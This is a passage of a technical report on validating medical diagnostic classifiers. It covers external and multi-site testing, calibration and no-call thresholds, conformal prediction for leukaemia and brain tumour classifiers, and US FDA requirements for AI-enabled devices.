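The last step matters because a classifier trained on fewer samples usually does worse, and without it that loss would be wrongly attributed to the batches. The AUC was 0.943 on unseen batches and 0.954 on the random splits, so the classifier seems to have lost little performance. But the 95% interval for the unseen batches ran from 0.822 to 1.000, so the loss could be much larger.

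The most common kind of batch effect can also leave the AUC unchanged, because the AUC depends only on the order of the patients' scores. If a new reagent raises every score by 0.2, the order stays the same, but some healthy people now score above a fixed cutoff. Developers should therefore also report sensitivity and specificity at the cutoff they intend to use.

Stackpole and colleagues did a similar test with the source of the blood samples. Training on samples from hospitals in Los Angeles and testing on samples from a commercial supplier gave an AUC of 0.992, and the reverse gave 0.954. Both were close to the AUCs from random splits. The same group had measured all the samples with the same method, so this tested the effect of different collection and patients, but not of a new laboratory. They also had 66 samples that other researchers had measured by a different sequencing method.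 Parts of the classifier worked well on these, but the full classifier could not run because its last step used fixed cutoffs and the scores now had a different range.

Some studies instead split the samples from each source between training and testing. *A scalable deep-learning framework for cancer detection*, also about DNA in the blood, put 70% of the samples from each contributing study into training and 30% into testing. This makes the two sets similar, but the test result does not predict performance on samples from a study left out of training.

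Before choosing a design, developers can check whether the batch, the processing date or the hospital alone predicts the diagnosis. The supplementary figures for *Machine learning enables detection of early-stage colorectal cancer by whole-genome sequencing* include this check. If the date alone predicts the diagnosis better than chance, a random split is unsafe.

### Holding out hospitals

To test on new hospitals, developers train on all hospitals but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a worked example with three centres and 200 cases from each. Accuracy is 93.0% when the centres are mixed and averages 76.7% when each is held out in turn. The three held-out results are 89%, 80% and 61%, so if the third centre relied on the average, it would expect much higher accuracy than it would get.

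*Cyst-X* (2025) applies this design to MRI scans of pancreatic cysts from seven centres. The program that outlined the pancreas did almost as well at unseen centres as at familiar ones, with 86.3% and 86.8% overlap with the correct outline, respectively, on one type of scan. Cyst risk classification transferred less well. A DenseNet-121 reached an AUC of 0.71 on one type of scan and 0.77 on the other when the researchers pooled all the held-out patients, but its results varied widely between centres.

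Pooled figures can be misleading in this design, because a different network is tested on each held-out centre. If one network generally gives higher scores, its healthy patients can rank above another network's ill patients. For one version, the pooled AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.78 after the researchers put each network's scores on a common scale, without using any data from the held-out centre.

*Multi-Cohort Transcriptomic Subtyping of B-Cell Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia* reports a gene-expression classifier trained on 1,279 patients from six North American groups and validated in 767 Australian patients. The researchers discarded 64% of the 18,503 usable genes because differences between the groups distorted their measurements. The classifier's positive predictive value was at least 87% for six subtypes, covering 32% of patients, and between 52% and 73% for five others, covering 40%.

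Beder and colleagues trained ALLCatchR2 on 11 groups of patients and tested it on 203 samples from three others, where it assigned 99.5% to the right main leukaemia subtype. But those three groups had also helped to define the subtypes, and the researchers had kept only samples that clearly fitted one. On 265 patients who had not been used to train the classifier or define the subtypes, 92.7% of predictions matched the genetic changes found in the leukaemia. This second result is more informative, although it was measured against a different reference standard.

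A lower score at a new hospital may mean that the classifier has failed there, or only that the patients are harder to diagnose. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) describes a way to separate these explanations by grouping the outside patients according to how closely they resemble the development data. Prediction errors grew as similarity decreased. If a classifier does well on the similar patients, developers might restrict its intended use to such patients instead of rebuilding it.

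### How much performance falls at new sites

Reviews of recent studies usually find that classifiers perform modestly worse on average at new hospitals, but the change varies widely. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* covers classifiers that predict death and other events in intensive care. Their AUC was on average 0.037 lower at new hospitals, but individual changes ranged from a rise of 0.140 to a fall of 0.391. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, the AUC for detecting cancer fell by an average of 0.12 on two outside collections of mammograms.

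*Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists a voice classifier whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 and an MRI classifier whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at an Indian hospital. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* reviews three studies of eye melanoma in which performance also held up. In one, the AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.931, perhaps because the outside patients differed in how often the disease had progressed.

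*Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* shows why an average is a poor guide for a single hospital. Pooled sensitivity was similar in studies with only internal tests (92%) and studies with outside patients (90%). But for the outside tests, the 95% prediction interval, the range expected to contain the result of a new study, ran from 32% to 99%.

These averages cover only the minority of classifiers that researchers have tested on outside data. Only 9 of the 29 lupus studies tested on outside patients, and *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found external testing in 40 of 213 studies. Most of those 40 tested across public datasets, sometimes two yearly editions of the same one, and few used data from independent hospitals.

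### Equally accurate classifiers that fail differently

One reason for these surprises is that a training procedure can often produce many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data but behave differently in use. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues called this underspecification. Le and Cao's ten digit-recognition networks, which were equally accurate but differed greatly in proved robustness, are an example.

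*Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* compares nine neural networks that detect heart murmurs from sound recordings. On the internal test, their AUCs were all between about 0.82 and 0.90, and a network with 30 million parameters did no better than one with about a million. The results on two outside datasets were very different from the internal ones and also differed from each other, which a hospital could not have predicted from the internal test.

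Classifiers with different designs can also disagree about particular diseases. *Multimodal classification of molecular subtypes in pediatric acute lymphoblastic leukemia* compares three gene-expression classifiers, including the researchers' own. In held-out samples, they correctly classified 100%, 33% and 67% of patients with the subtype iAMP21. These percentages would fit a group of only three patients, so they can't justify choosing one classifier over another, but they show that overall accuracy is a poor guide to performance on a rare subtype.

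Developers can measure underspecification by training the same design several times with different seeds and running the stress tests on every version. If the results differ a lot, one version's good results may be luck. They can then add training data that rule out the bad versions, such as blurred images or samples from more laboratories, and test again on kinds of variation that the new data did not include.

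### Prospective patients

In a prospective test, developers fix the software, the cutoffs and the pass mark, and then apply the classifier to patients as they arrive. These patients include some with clotted samples, two diseases or no leukaemia, whereas existing collections mostly contain samples that someone chose to keep. The test also includes the staff who will operate the system. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed part of IDx-DR's drop in sensitivity between the laboratory and the trial to newly trained photographers.

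The safest way to begin is to run the classifier without showing doctors its results. Patients then get their usual care, and the laboratory can compare the classifier's results with the final diagnoses. Learning how doctors react to the results requires a later stage in which they see them.

*Ultra-fast deep-learned CNS tumour classification during surgery* describes such a progression for Sturgeon, the brain tumour network. The researchers first tested it on stored data from 50 tumours, using only the amount a laboratory can collect in 20 to 40 minutes of sequencing, and it classified 45 correctly. They then used it during 25 operations, which is enough to find out whether a result can arrive in time for the surgeon but too few for a useful estimate of accuracy.

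Rare diseases are the main gap. Showing an error rate below 1% on a subtype requires 299 patients who have it, so if the subtype makes up 2% of patients, a trial would need about 14,950 patients in total. Developers therefore usually have to add stored samples of rare subtypes, which brings back the problems of selected collections.

### What passing every test cannot show

A classifier that passes at every hospital tested can still fail at the next one. The 3/n rule is too rough when only a few hospitals are tested, but the calculation behind it still works. If the classifier passes at all three hospitals tested, the share of hospitals where it would fail could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. With seven hospitals the limit is 35%, and it takes 59 to bring it below 5%. Even these limits assume that the hospitals are a random sample, but hospitals that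 join a study tend to have good equipment and an interest in the subject.

The tests also reproduce any errors in the reference standard, so a classifier that makes a mistake common to all the hospitals will pass everywhere. Simulated tests cover only the faults their designers anticipated, and prospective tests cover only the period in which they ran, so laboratories have to keep checking after release. Accuracy also does not prove that patients benefit. A leukaemia classifier could be right every time and make no difference to care if the haematologist already knows the answer from other tests before its report arrives.

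## Calibrated confidence and the decision not to report

Even a classifier that performs well in evaluation will be wrong about some patients. The confidence score can help a laboratory find these errors, because results with low scores are usually wrong more often. The laboratory can withhold those results and rely on other tests. To do this well, it has to know how often results with a given score are right and count the patients whose results it withholds.

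### Checking calibration with bins

In a well-calibrated classifier, 90% of the results with a score of 0.9 are right. Few patients have exactly the same score, so developers check calibration by grouping samples with known diagnoses into score ranges, called bins. They then compare each bin's average score with its share of correct results. The table shows an invented classifier that made 50 errors on 1,000 samples.

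| Score | Samples | Average score | Correct results | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.80 | 60 | 0.70 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.80–0.95 | 90 | 0.90 | 74 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 0.95–1.00 | 850 | 0.99 | 840 | 0.99 | below 0.01 |

Developers often summarise such a table as the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of samples in each bin. Here it is below 0.02 because 850 samples are in the top bin. But the classifier's confidence is 8 to 10 percentage points too high for the 150 patients whose diagnosis is in doubt, so developers should publish the bins too.

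The lowest bin has only 60 samples, so its true accuracy could be between about 47% and 72%, and the gap of 0.10 may be due to chance.

### Recalibrating the score

The simplest repair, temperature scaling, divides all the network's scores by one number, T, before the softmax step. Developers choose the T that makes the probabilities best fit a set of samples not used in training. The network gets nearly all of its training samples right, so its high confidence would look justified on them.

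In a two-class network, T = 1.5 lowers a confidence of 0.90 to 0.81, which suits the middle bin, but it lowers 0.99 to 0.96, which is too low for the top bin. Developers can instead replace each score with the share of correct results in its bin. Isotonic regression refines this method by fitting the bin edges as well, while ensuring that a higher score never gets a lower probability. Both methods need more samples than temperature scaling, which fits only one number.

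Scores also lose their calibration when the classifier moves to a hospital with a different mix of patients. Suppose developers calibrated a classifier on a group in which half the patients had AML, and a children's hospital uses it where 20% of patients have it. In the first group, a score of 0.8 for AML means odds of 4 to 1. The odds of AML before the test are a quarter as high in the hospital (1 to 4 instead of 1 to 1), so the same score there means odds of 1 to 1, or a 50% chance of AML. This correction assumes that each disease produces the same distribution of readings in both places.

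Recalibration doesn't correct any diagnosis. In a two-class network, temperature scaling also keeps the patients in the same order of confidence, so a laboratory that adjusts its cutoff to match will withhold the same results as before.

### Choosing a no-call threshold

The confidence threshold for reporting depends on how much worse a wrong result is than no result. Suppose a wrong result does harm E, a no-call does harm N, and the result has probability p of being right. Reporting is better if (1 − p) × E < N, or equivalently p > 1 − N/E. If a wrong leukaemia treatment does 20 times as much harm as a delay, the threshold is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95.

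Suppose the laboratory in the invented example reports only results with a score of at least 0.95. Before, it reported all 1,000 samples, with 50 errors. Now it reports 850, with 10 errors, and withholds the other 150 as no-calls. The error rate among reported results falls from 5% to 1.2%. However, the classifier had classified 110 of the 150 withheld samples correctly, so the share of patients who get a correct result falls from 95% to 84%.

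The laboratory has avoided 40 errors by issuing 150 no-calls, or 3.75 no-calls per error avoided. The threshold therefore does more good than harm only if an error is more than 3.75 times as harmful as a no-call. This estimate is slightly optimistic, because the replacement tests also make mistakes, and the withheld samples are probably harder than average for them too.

The burden falls mostly on the 150 patients who get no result. They wait longer, and some need a second marrow sample, which is painful. The hospital or insurer pays for the extra tests. The manufacturer bears little of this burden and can advertise an error rate of 1.2%. The no-calls can also be concentrated in one group. If 200 of the 1,000 patients have AML and 90 of the no-calls are theirs, 45% of patients with AML get no result, compared with 7.5% of the others. A hospital without the alternative tests may have nothing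 to offer these patients.

The threshold has to be confirmed on fresh samples. Even if only 10 of 850 new reported results were wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 2.0% at 95% confidence.

### How crossNN sets its cutoffs

crossNN, the brain tumour network from Yuan and colleagues, issues no-calls of this kind. They trained it on 2,801 samples from 82 tumour classes and nine kinds of non-tumour tissue, all measured on one type of microarray, the 450K. It has no hidden layer, so each class score is a weighted sum of the chemical marks on the DNA.

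Yuan and colleagues used the Youden index to choose the network's cutoffs of 0.4 for microarrays and 0.2 for sequencing. Here the index adds the share of correct results that the laboratory reports to the share of wrong results that it withholds, so withholding 1% of the correct results counts the same as reporting 1% of the wrong ones. Before any cutoff, the network assigned 1,998 tumours to the right family and 92 to a wrong one, so one reported error counts as much as about 22 withheld correct results.

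They also trained a second network for 178 tumour types from the whole body. It makes more errors, and the same calculation gives a ratio of about 7. The ratio depends on the network's accuracy, not on how much harm an error does to a patient, so a hospital should not treat these cutoffs as clinical decisions.

The article does not list no-call rates, but they can be calculated from its precision (the share of reported results that are right) and sensitivity (the share of all tumours that get a correct report). For the 450K array, these figures fit 567 correct and two wrong reports among 610 tumours, which leaves 41 no-calls.

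| Platform | Tumours | Right family before cutoff | Precision after cutoff | No-calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450K microarray | 610 | 97.9% | 99.6% | 41 (7%) |
| EPIC microarray | 554 | 94.8% | 99.0% | 54 (10%) |
| EPICv2 microarray | 133 | 97.0% | 100% | 14 (11%) |
| Nanopore sequencing, older chemistry (R9) | 415 | 96.4% | 99.0% | 34 (8%) |
| Nanopore sequencing, newer chemistry (R10) | 129 | 92.2% | 96.5% | 15 (12%) |
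| Targeted sequencing | 124 | 89.5% | 99.1% | 14 (11%) |
| Whole-genome sequencing | 125 | 93.6% | 99.1% | 18 (14%) |
| All | 2,090 | 95.6% | 99.1% | 190 (9%) |

The cutoffs withheld 75 of the 92 errors, along with 115 correct results. That is about 2.5 no-calls for each error avoided, fewer than in the invented example. The cutoffs worked least well for the newer nanopore chemistry, where four of the 114 reported results were wrong. The whole-body network, tested on 5,379 tumours, reached a precision of 97.8% but issued no-calls for about 29% of them, or roughly 1,600, of which about 1,000 would have been correct.

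Yuan and colleagues also ran Sturgeon, a deeper network trained on the same data, on the 2,090 brain tumours. Raising its cutoff from 0.8 to 0.95 added about 250 no-calls and avoided about 33 errors. As a cutoff rises, each additional error avoided usually requires more no-calls.

### crossNN in other laboratories

No-call rates in ordinary practice are probably higher than these, because the researchers left out tumours whose true diagnosis was unclear. In *Clinical Evaluation of the CrossNN DNA Methylation Classifier* (2026), crossNN gave a correct and confident result for 76.1% of 205 tumours measured on the EPICv2 microarray, compared with the developers' figure of 89.5% for that platform. The later study compared results with the World Health Organization's tumour types, which may be a stricter test than crossNN's broader families. Combining crossNN with the established Heidelberg classifier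 improved diagnostic accuracy by about 10%, so a second classifier may help some patients with no-calls.

In *Diagnostic evaluation of long-read nanopore sequencing for pediatric CNS tumors*, crossNN correctly classified 18 of 20 childhood tumours. Both errors scored below 0.30, as did two correct results. Sturgeon also misclassified two tumours, but both errors scored at least 0.80 and one at least 0.95, so its cutoff would not have excluded them. Twenty patients are too few to rank the two networks.

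Laboratories also use different cutoffs. That study called a crossNN score below 0.30 low, while *Nanopore-based DNA methylation profiling for rapid molecular classification of NOS/NEC CNS tumors* accepted scores from 0.2, so a tumour scoring 0.25 would get a confident result only in the second. Retraining can move the cutoff further. *DNA methylation profiling enables subclassification of mucinous ovarian carcinoma* added 37 ovarian samples to the whole-body training set and then chose a microarray cutoff of 0.6 by hand, twice the original 0.3.

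Gene-expression classifiers for leukaemia have similar rules. ALLIUM, introduced in *Multimodal classification of molecular subtypes in pediatric acute lymphoblastic leukemia*, names a subtype only if its score is above 0.5. Lysenkova Wiklander, Zachariah and colleagues (2025), in *Error Reduction in Leukemia Machine Learning Classification With Conformal Prediction*, applied it to 257 patients with a known subtype. It was right about 234, wrong about 19 and gave no result for four. It withheld 1.6% of results, and 7.5% of those it reported were wrong. The corresponding figures for crossNN were 9% and 0.9%. The two tasks differ in difficulty, but a cutoff of 0.5 removes few of ALLIUM's errors. Another leukaemia classifier, ALLSorts, left two of 32 patients unclassified in *Genetic characterization of pediatric B-cell acute lymphoblastic leukemia in Argentina*. Only 18 of its results could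 be compared with standard tests, and 17 of those agreed.

### Diseases missing from the training data

Because softmax values always add up to 1, high confidence in AML means only that the sample looks much more like AML than like ALL, and it may look like neither. Confidence can also rise as a sample moves away from anything in the training data. In a network without biases, doubling every input doubles the class scores. The earlier scores of 2 and 1 gave a confidence of 0.73. Doubling them to 4 and 2 raises it to 0.88, and doubling again to 8 and 4 raises it to 0.98.

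Such samples do reach laboratories. *Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors* describes 96 children whose samples went through a brain tumour classifier. Eleven had tumours of other kinds, such as neuroblastoma, and ten had no tumour. Rare subtypes also cause this problem. ALLIUM's training data lacked at least five rare leukaemia subtypes, so it cannot assign them. When Lysenkova Wiklander and colleagues ran it on 126 patients whose subtype was unknown, it assigned a subtype to 97. Some of these patients may have a subtype that ALLIUM covers but earlier tests missed, while others may have one it does not cover, and the score alone does not separate the two groups.

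Out-of-scope detection adds a separate check before the classifier. One method measures how far a sample's readings lie from the nearest training samples:

1. Developers calculate this distance for 99 samples that have one of the listed diseases but were not in the training set.
2. The laboratory calculates it for the new patient.
3. If at most four of the 99 are at least as far away, it issues a no-call.

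If the new patient has a listed disease and resembles the 99, the chance of refusal is at most 5%, because the patient is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. This guarantee does not cover how many patients with unlisted diseases the check will catch, because those diseases can still produce readings close to the training data. Developers have to measure that with real samples of the diseases most likely to arrive by mistake. A new reagent lot can push many samples past the limit, which at least alerts the laboratory to the change.

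Developers can also add classes for the samples they expect, as Yuan and colleagues did with non-tumour tissue. This helps with those kinds of sample but gives no guarantee for others.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single class with a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability. To reach 90% with 99 calibration samples, developers proceed as follows:

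1. For each sample, they calculate 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true class. A high value means that the network did badly.
2. They sort the 99 values and take the 90th smallest, for example 0.7.
3. For a new patient, they list every class with a probability of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

A patient with 0.9 for ALL and 0.1 for AML gets "ALL", and one with 0.65 and 0.35 gets "ALL or AML". The new patient's value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so at least 90% of the time it is among the lowest 90 and the set contains the true class. This holds for any network, however badly calibrated, provided that the new patient is exchangeable with the calibration samples, meaning that their order of arrival carries no information. A new laboratory or a different mix of patients breaks this assumption.

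The 90% coverage is an average over all patients, so fewer than 90% of the reports that name one class may be correct. Suppose that every patient has ALL or AML, and that 200 of 1,000 patients get the report "ALL or AML", which must be correct. If 100 of the 1,000 reports miss the true class, all 100 are among the 800 that name one class, so 12.5% of those are wrong.

Lysenkova Wiklander and colleagues applied a variant called conformal risk control to ALLIUM. Developers choose the average rate of missed subtypes they will tolerate, and the method finds the score cutoff that keeps misses within that limit. They calibrated the cutoff on 594 patients from one collection and tested it on the 257 patients from other collections.

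| Report | True subtype missing | Several subtypes listed | Average number listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLIUM alone | 23 patients (8.9%) | | |
| Tolerance 15% | 17 (6.6%) | 29 | 1.11 |
| Tolerance 10% | 10 (3.9%) | 65 | 1.31 |
| Tolerance 7.5% | 9 (3.5%) | 103 | 1.53 |

Lowering the tolerance from 10% to 7.5% led to the right subtype being found for one more patient and an ambiguous report for 38 more. A haematologist can use a set of two subtypes to choose the next test, so these reports are more useful than no-calls. They do not settle the diagnosis.

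Average miss rates also hide large differences between subtypes. In repeated tests on all 851 patients with one known subtype, the miss rate at the 7.5% tolerance was 0% for some subtypes and 28% for BCR::ABL1-like leukaemia. Developers can calibrate each subtype separately, but they then need at least 19 calibration patients with that subtype for a tolerance of 5%, and at least 99 for 1%.

The method also exceeded its tolerance on 65 patients who had more than one subtype, missing 23.9% of their subtypes at the 7.5% setting. The calibration patients each had only one subtype, so the two groups were not exchangeable and the guarantee did not apply. An empty set, in which no class passes the cutoff, often means that the sample is unusual, but conformal prediction does not guarantee that an unlisted disease will produce an empty set.

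### Bounding calibration error when the image changes

A small change to an image can alter the confidence score without altering the class, and a certificate for the predicted class does not cover this. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, propose a limit on the calibration gap in each bin after any change of size up to R:

gap after the change ≤ measured gap + √(ln(2/α)/(2m)) + L × R

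Here m is the number of samples in the bin, α is the accepted chance of error (0.05), and L is how fast the confidence can change as the image changes. With 200 samples in a bin, the middle term, which covers sampling error, is about 0.096. Even with a measured gap of 0 and no change to the image, as few as 80% of results with a score of 0.90 could then be right. Reducing the middle term to 0.01 would take about 18,000 samples per bin.

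The last term has a weakness. L has to be the steepest slope anywhere within distance R of the image, but Fillioux and colleagues use the slope at the image itself, which they describe as an approximation. Suppose the slope at the image is 0, but a hidden unit switches on at a distance of 0.04, after which the confidence falls by 5 for each unit of distance. At a distance of 0.1 the confidence has fallen by 0.3, but the formula gives a fall of 0.

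They also use the sampling term to cover the loss of accuracy when the image changes, but that term only bounds the difference between accuracy on a sample of patients and accuracy on all such patients, for the same kind of image. It shrinks towards 0 as the number of samples grows, but the loss of accuracy under attack does not.

This second fault is partly repairable. If the confidence stays above 0.5 throughout the permitted changes, no other class can overtake the predicted one, so accuracy on those images cannot change. But that argument requires a true upper limit on L, which the method lacks, and it does not apply to bins below 0.5, which occur when there are three or more classes.

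The researchers tested the bound on 11 sets of medical images with R = 0.1. Spread evenly over 224 × 224 pixels, this is about a tenth of a grey level per pixel, far less than most real differences between scanners. They measured coverage, the share of bins in which the gap on test images stayed within the bound. With α at 0.05, coverage should be at least 95%.

On the eight datasets with similar calibration and test images, coverage was between 90% and 99% for transformer networks. For the two smaller transformers, it was 90% or 91% under three of the four attack programs. Coverage under the worst changes may be lower, since attack programs can miss them. Two simpler methods used the measured gap on altered images as the bound, with no margin for sampling error, and unsurprisingly covered fewer than half of the bins.

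On the three datasets whose test images differ from the calibration images, coverage for transformers was often at least 60% and at best 93%. For ResNet-18, it was 57% under random noise and 23% under two of the attacks, compared with 27% for the simpler method calibrated on the same attack. Fillioux and colleagues acknowledge that this shift between calibration and test images violates the assumption behind their bound.

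The bound is also loose where it holds. For the two smaller transformers on familiar data, it differed from the true gap by 0.32 to 0.50 on average. With a bound that loose, a laboratory cannot tell whether a score of 0.9 means that 90% or 50% of results are right, so the bound is no basis for a no-call threshold. Remeasuring the bins on images altered by the scanner's typical errors would probably be more useful, although it gives an estimate and not a guarantee.

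## What United States regulators require and accept

A manufacturer that wants to sell a diagnostic classifier in the United States sends the FDA a marketing submission with evidence that the device is safe and effective. The evidence required depends on how much harm the device could do and whether a similar device is already on sale.

### Three routes to the market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, from class I (lowest) to class III (highest). Most diagnostic software falls into class II and takes the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two devices must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The predicate for an AI-enabled device doesn't have to use AI, so a neural network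 could reach the market by comparison with a much simpler test.

If a low- or moderate-risk device has no predicate, the manufacturer can submit a De Novo request. If FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type and usually sets special controls, which are requirements for every device of that type. Later products can use the new device as their predicate. Class III devices need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must show safety and effectiveness with evidence on the device itself.

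| Route | Situation | What the manufacturer must show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Similar device already on sale | Substantial equivalence to it | Prosigna, 2013 |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, no similar device | Safety and effectiveness under the controls for the new type | IDx-DR, 2018 |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Safety and effectiveness on its own evidence | FoundationOne CDx, a DNA test that helps choose cancer drugs, 2017 |

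The leukaemia network would probably need a De Novo request, unless FDA accepted an existing test as its predicate. The agency used the De Novo route in 2017 for ClearLLab, a set of antibodies that helps laboratories detect leukaemias and lymphomas.

### Analytical and clinical validation

Analytical validation shows that a test measures correctly and repeatably. For a gene-expression classifier, it covers repeat runs, the minimum amount of RNA, and differences between instruments, operators and reagent lots. Clinical validation shows that the result matches the patient's condition or predicts the patient's outcome. A test needs both, because a classifier can give the same wrong result every time, or be right on average but give a different result when a laboratory repeats the test.

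AI developers often use "validation" to mean the data on which they tune a network, while FDA uses it to mean evidence that the finished device meets the needs of its intended use. To avoid confusion, the agency advises manufacturers not to use the word in the first sense in their submissions.

### MammaPrint, a test that started in one laboratory

MammaPrint estimates the risk that a breast cancer will spread. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the original version, the test measures the activity of 70 genes with a microarray, and only the Amsterdam laboratory of its maker, Agendia, could run it. FDA created a new class II device type for it in 2007. The summary has a 510(k) title because companies then had to file a 510(k) before requesting De Novo classification.

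MammaPrint, which is not a neural network, compares a tumour's 70 gene readings with the average profile of patients whose cancer did not spread, and converts the similarity into an index. Each gene has nine spots on the chip, according to a later FDA decision summary. Averaging nine independent readings divides their random error by three but does not reduce an error that affects the whole chip.

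A MammaPrint summary published by FDA describes an independent European group of 302 patients who had no drug treatment after surgery. After ten years, 88% of those with a low-risk result were free of metastases, compared with 71% of those with a high-risk result, a gap of 17 percentage points. In an earlier series, which the summary lists as both training and validation, the figures were 87% and 44%, a gap of 43 points. The reuse of training patients probably explains part of the larger gap in the earlier series, though the independent group also included older patients.

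For clinical validation of this prognostic test, FDA reviewed differences between groups of patients. A low-risk result means only that metastasis is less likely, so it is not necessarily wrong if the patient later develops one. A classifier that distinguishes ALL from AML, by contrast, can be right or wrong about each patient.

FDA tied the authorisation closely to the equipment. Agendia needed another 510(k) when it added a second scanner and replaced its microarray with a denser one, although the 70 genes stayed the same. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Memorandum* for a version that uses preserved tissue names two laboratories, in Amsterdam and in Irvine, California. A kit that replaces the microarray with RNA sequencing went through its own FDA review.

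The public evidence can be hard to trace through these files. In one later MammaPrint 510(k), FDA recorded the precision results as "Same as previous submission" and referred readers to three earlier files.

### Prosigna and its limits

FDA received the Prosigna file on 3 January 2013 and cleared the test on 6 September under the device type established with MammaPrint. FDA's *Prosigna(TM) Breast Cancer Prognostic Gene Signature Assay* describes a profile of 58 genes, made up of the 50 PAM50 genes and eight that the software uses for normalisation. Prosigna compares the tumour with stored subtype profiles and combines the results with other measurements in a weighted sum, so it is not a neural network either.

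In the reproducibility study described earlier, Nielsen and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.9 points for the whole procedure. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a tumour whose true score is 3 points above a cutoff will fall below it in about 15% of repeat tests, compared with well under 1% for a tumour 10 points above.

*CAP Today*, a magazine for pathologists, reported that the US clearance was limited to postmenopausal women with early hormone-receptor-positive breast cancer who had had surgery. Laboratories must use the maker's nCounter Dx instrument. According to Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA files, the US report gives a score from 0 to 100 and a low, intermediate or high risk category. According to the manufacturer's European insert, Prosigna (2022), the European report also gives the tumour's molecular subtype. The US report therefore omits the subtype,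 even though the software uses the subtype profiles to calculate the score.

### Robustness evidence for an authorised neural network

The FDA created a new device type when it authorized IDx-DR, the retinopathy system, in 2018. The special controls for that type require clinical data on how much the output varies with the user and with the camera. This robustness requirement sets no numerical limit on that variation. The pivotal trial used newly trained staff at ten practices, so its sensitivity and specificity include errors caused by inexperienced photographers but do not show how large that effect was.

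AEYE-DS, which FDA later cleared for the same task, has published repeatability figures that can stand beside Prosigna's.

| | Prosigna | AEYE-DS, desktop camera |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Stored profiles and a weighted sum | Neural network |
| Repeated material | 43 tumours | 22 people |
| Main sources of variation | Site, pathologist and tissue section | Operator and photograph |
| Result | Standard deviation of 2.9 points | Agreement of 98.5% for one operator, 97.7% between operators |

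Prosigna's evidence is more informative because a standard deviation can be applied to a patient at any distance from a cutoff, whereas percentage agreement depends on how many of the 22 people were borderline cases. Prosigna's maker also deliberately varied the amount of RNA and the share of non-tumour tissue. The published AEYE-DS trials rely on repeat photographs and do not report results for images degraded by stated amounts. Neither product's published evidence includes a proof covering every change within a stated range.

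### The draft guidance of January 2025

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) gives the agency's most detailed recommendations on marketing submissions for AI-enabled devices. It is a draft, and even a final version would not bind manufacturers, who may use another approach that satisfies the law.

FDA recommends that manufacturers describe where and when they collected the data, how they cleaned the data, and how they established the reference standard, including its uncertainty. If doctors set the reference standard, the file should describe their qualifications, their grading rules and how often they disagreed. Test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and developers should not have access to the test data. Manufacturers should process test data only in ways that match real use, so they cannot remove poor samples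 of the kind the device would receive in a hospital.

The FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation. That is a low number for a claim about reliability, because passing at three hospitals is weak evidence that a classifier will work at others.

Manufacturers should fix a performance study's protocol, statistical analysis and performance goals before it begins. FDA considers a point estimate alone generally unacceptable for the primary analysis, so the confidence interval has to meet the goal. It did so for both measures in only one of the three AEYE-DS trials. Manufacturers should also report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, site and equipment. A subgroup needs enough patients for a statistical test only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it.

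When a doctor uses the classifier's output to make the decision, FDA also wants evidence of how well the doctor and device perform together. In imaging, this usually means a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the device.

A manufacturer's submission to FDA should address uncertainty in several places. The labelling should give confidence intervals for all performance estimates and list known limitations, such as having few training patients with a rare form of the disease. The model description should explain any calibration of the output. FDA lists calibration plots among the ways to assess a continuous risk score but sets no maximum calibration error, so the manufacturer has to justify a limit based on the clinical decision the score supports.

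FDA recommends a repeatability and reproducibility study where feasible and appropriate. It does not expect one for every device, since repeated X-rays, for example, would expose patients to unnecessary radiation. For these studies, it suggests analysing the network's continuous score and reporting the standard deviation for each patient, as Prosigna's maker did for that test's score.

FDA says manufacturers should assess robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use", to the extent that the risk justifies it. Its examples for images are shifts, rotations, changes in light and random noise, and it singles out software that uses an ordinary phone camera. FDA does not say how large the changes should be or what share of results must stay the same. A manufacturer could take the size of the changes from its own precision study and the acceptable share from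 its risk analysis.

Manufacturers address deliberate manipulation of inputs in the cybersecurity part of their submission. FDA describes attackers who alter an input to make a network misclassify it, and suggests training on such inputs and checking that new data fit expected patterns. It warns that this training can reduce accuracy and asks manufacturers to explain how they handled the trade-off. The minimum tests are penetration testing and fuzz testing, in which testers feed malformed inputs to the software. Neither test measures how easily a small change that leaves the input valid can alter a diagnosis.

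FDA also addresses no-calls that come from quality control. It gives the example of two skin-disease classifiers that use the same network. The one that rejects more images will look more accurate if the rejected images were the difficult ones. Manufacturers should therefore report how many cases the software rejects and repeat the analysis as if the network had been wrong about all of them, much like the earlier recalculation of IDx-DR's sensitivity.

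The guidance still appears to be a draft in early October 2026. In July, FDA's page marked it "Not for implementation", and no final version seems to have followed. FDA had put the final version on the B-list in its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, which meant it would publish the guidance "as resources permit" during the year that ended on 30 September. According to MedTech Dive, Michelle Tarver, who heads FDA's device centre, said the centre still planned to finish it.

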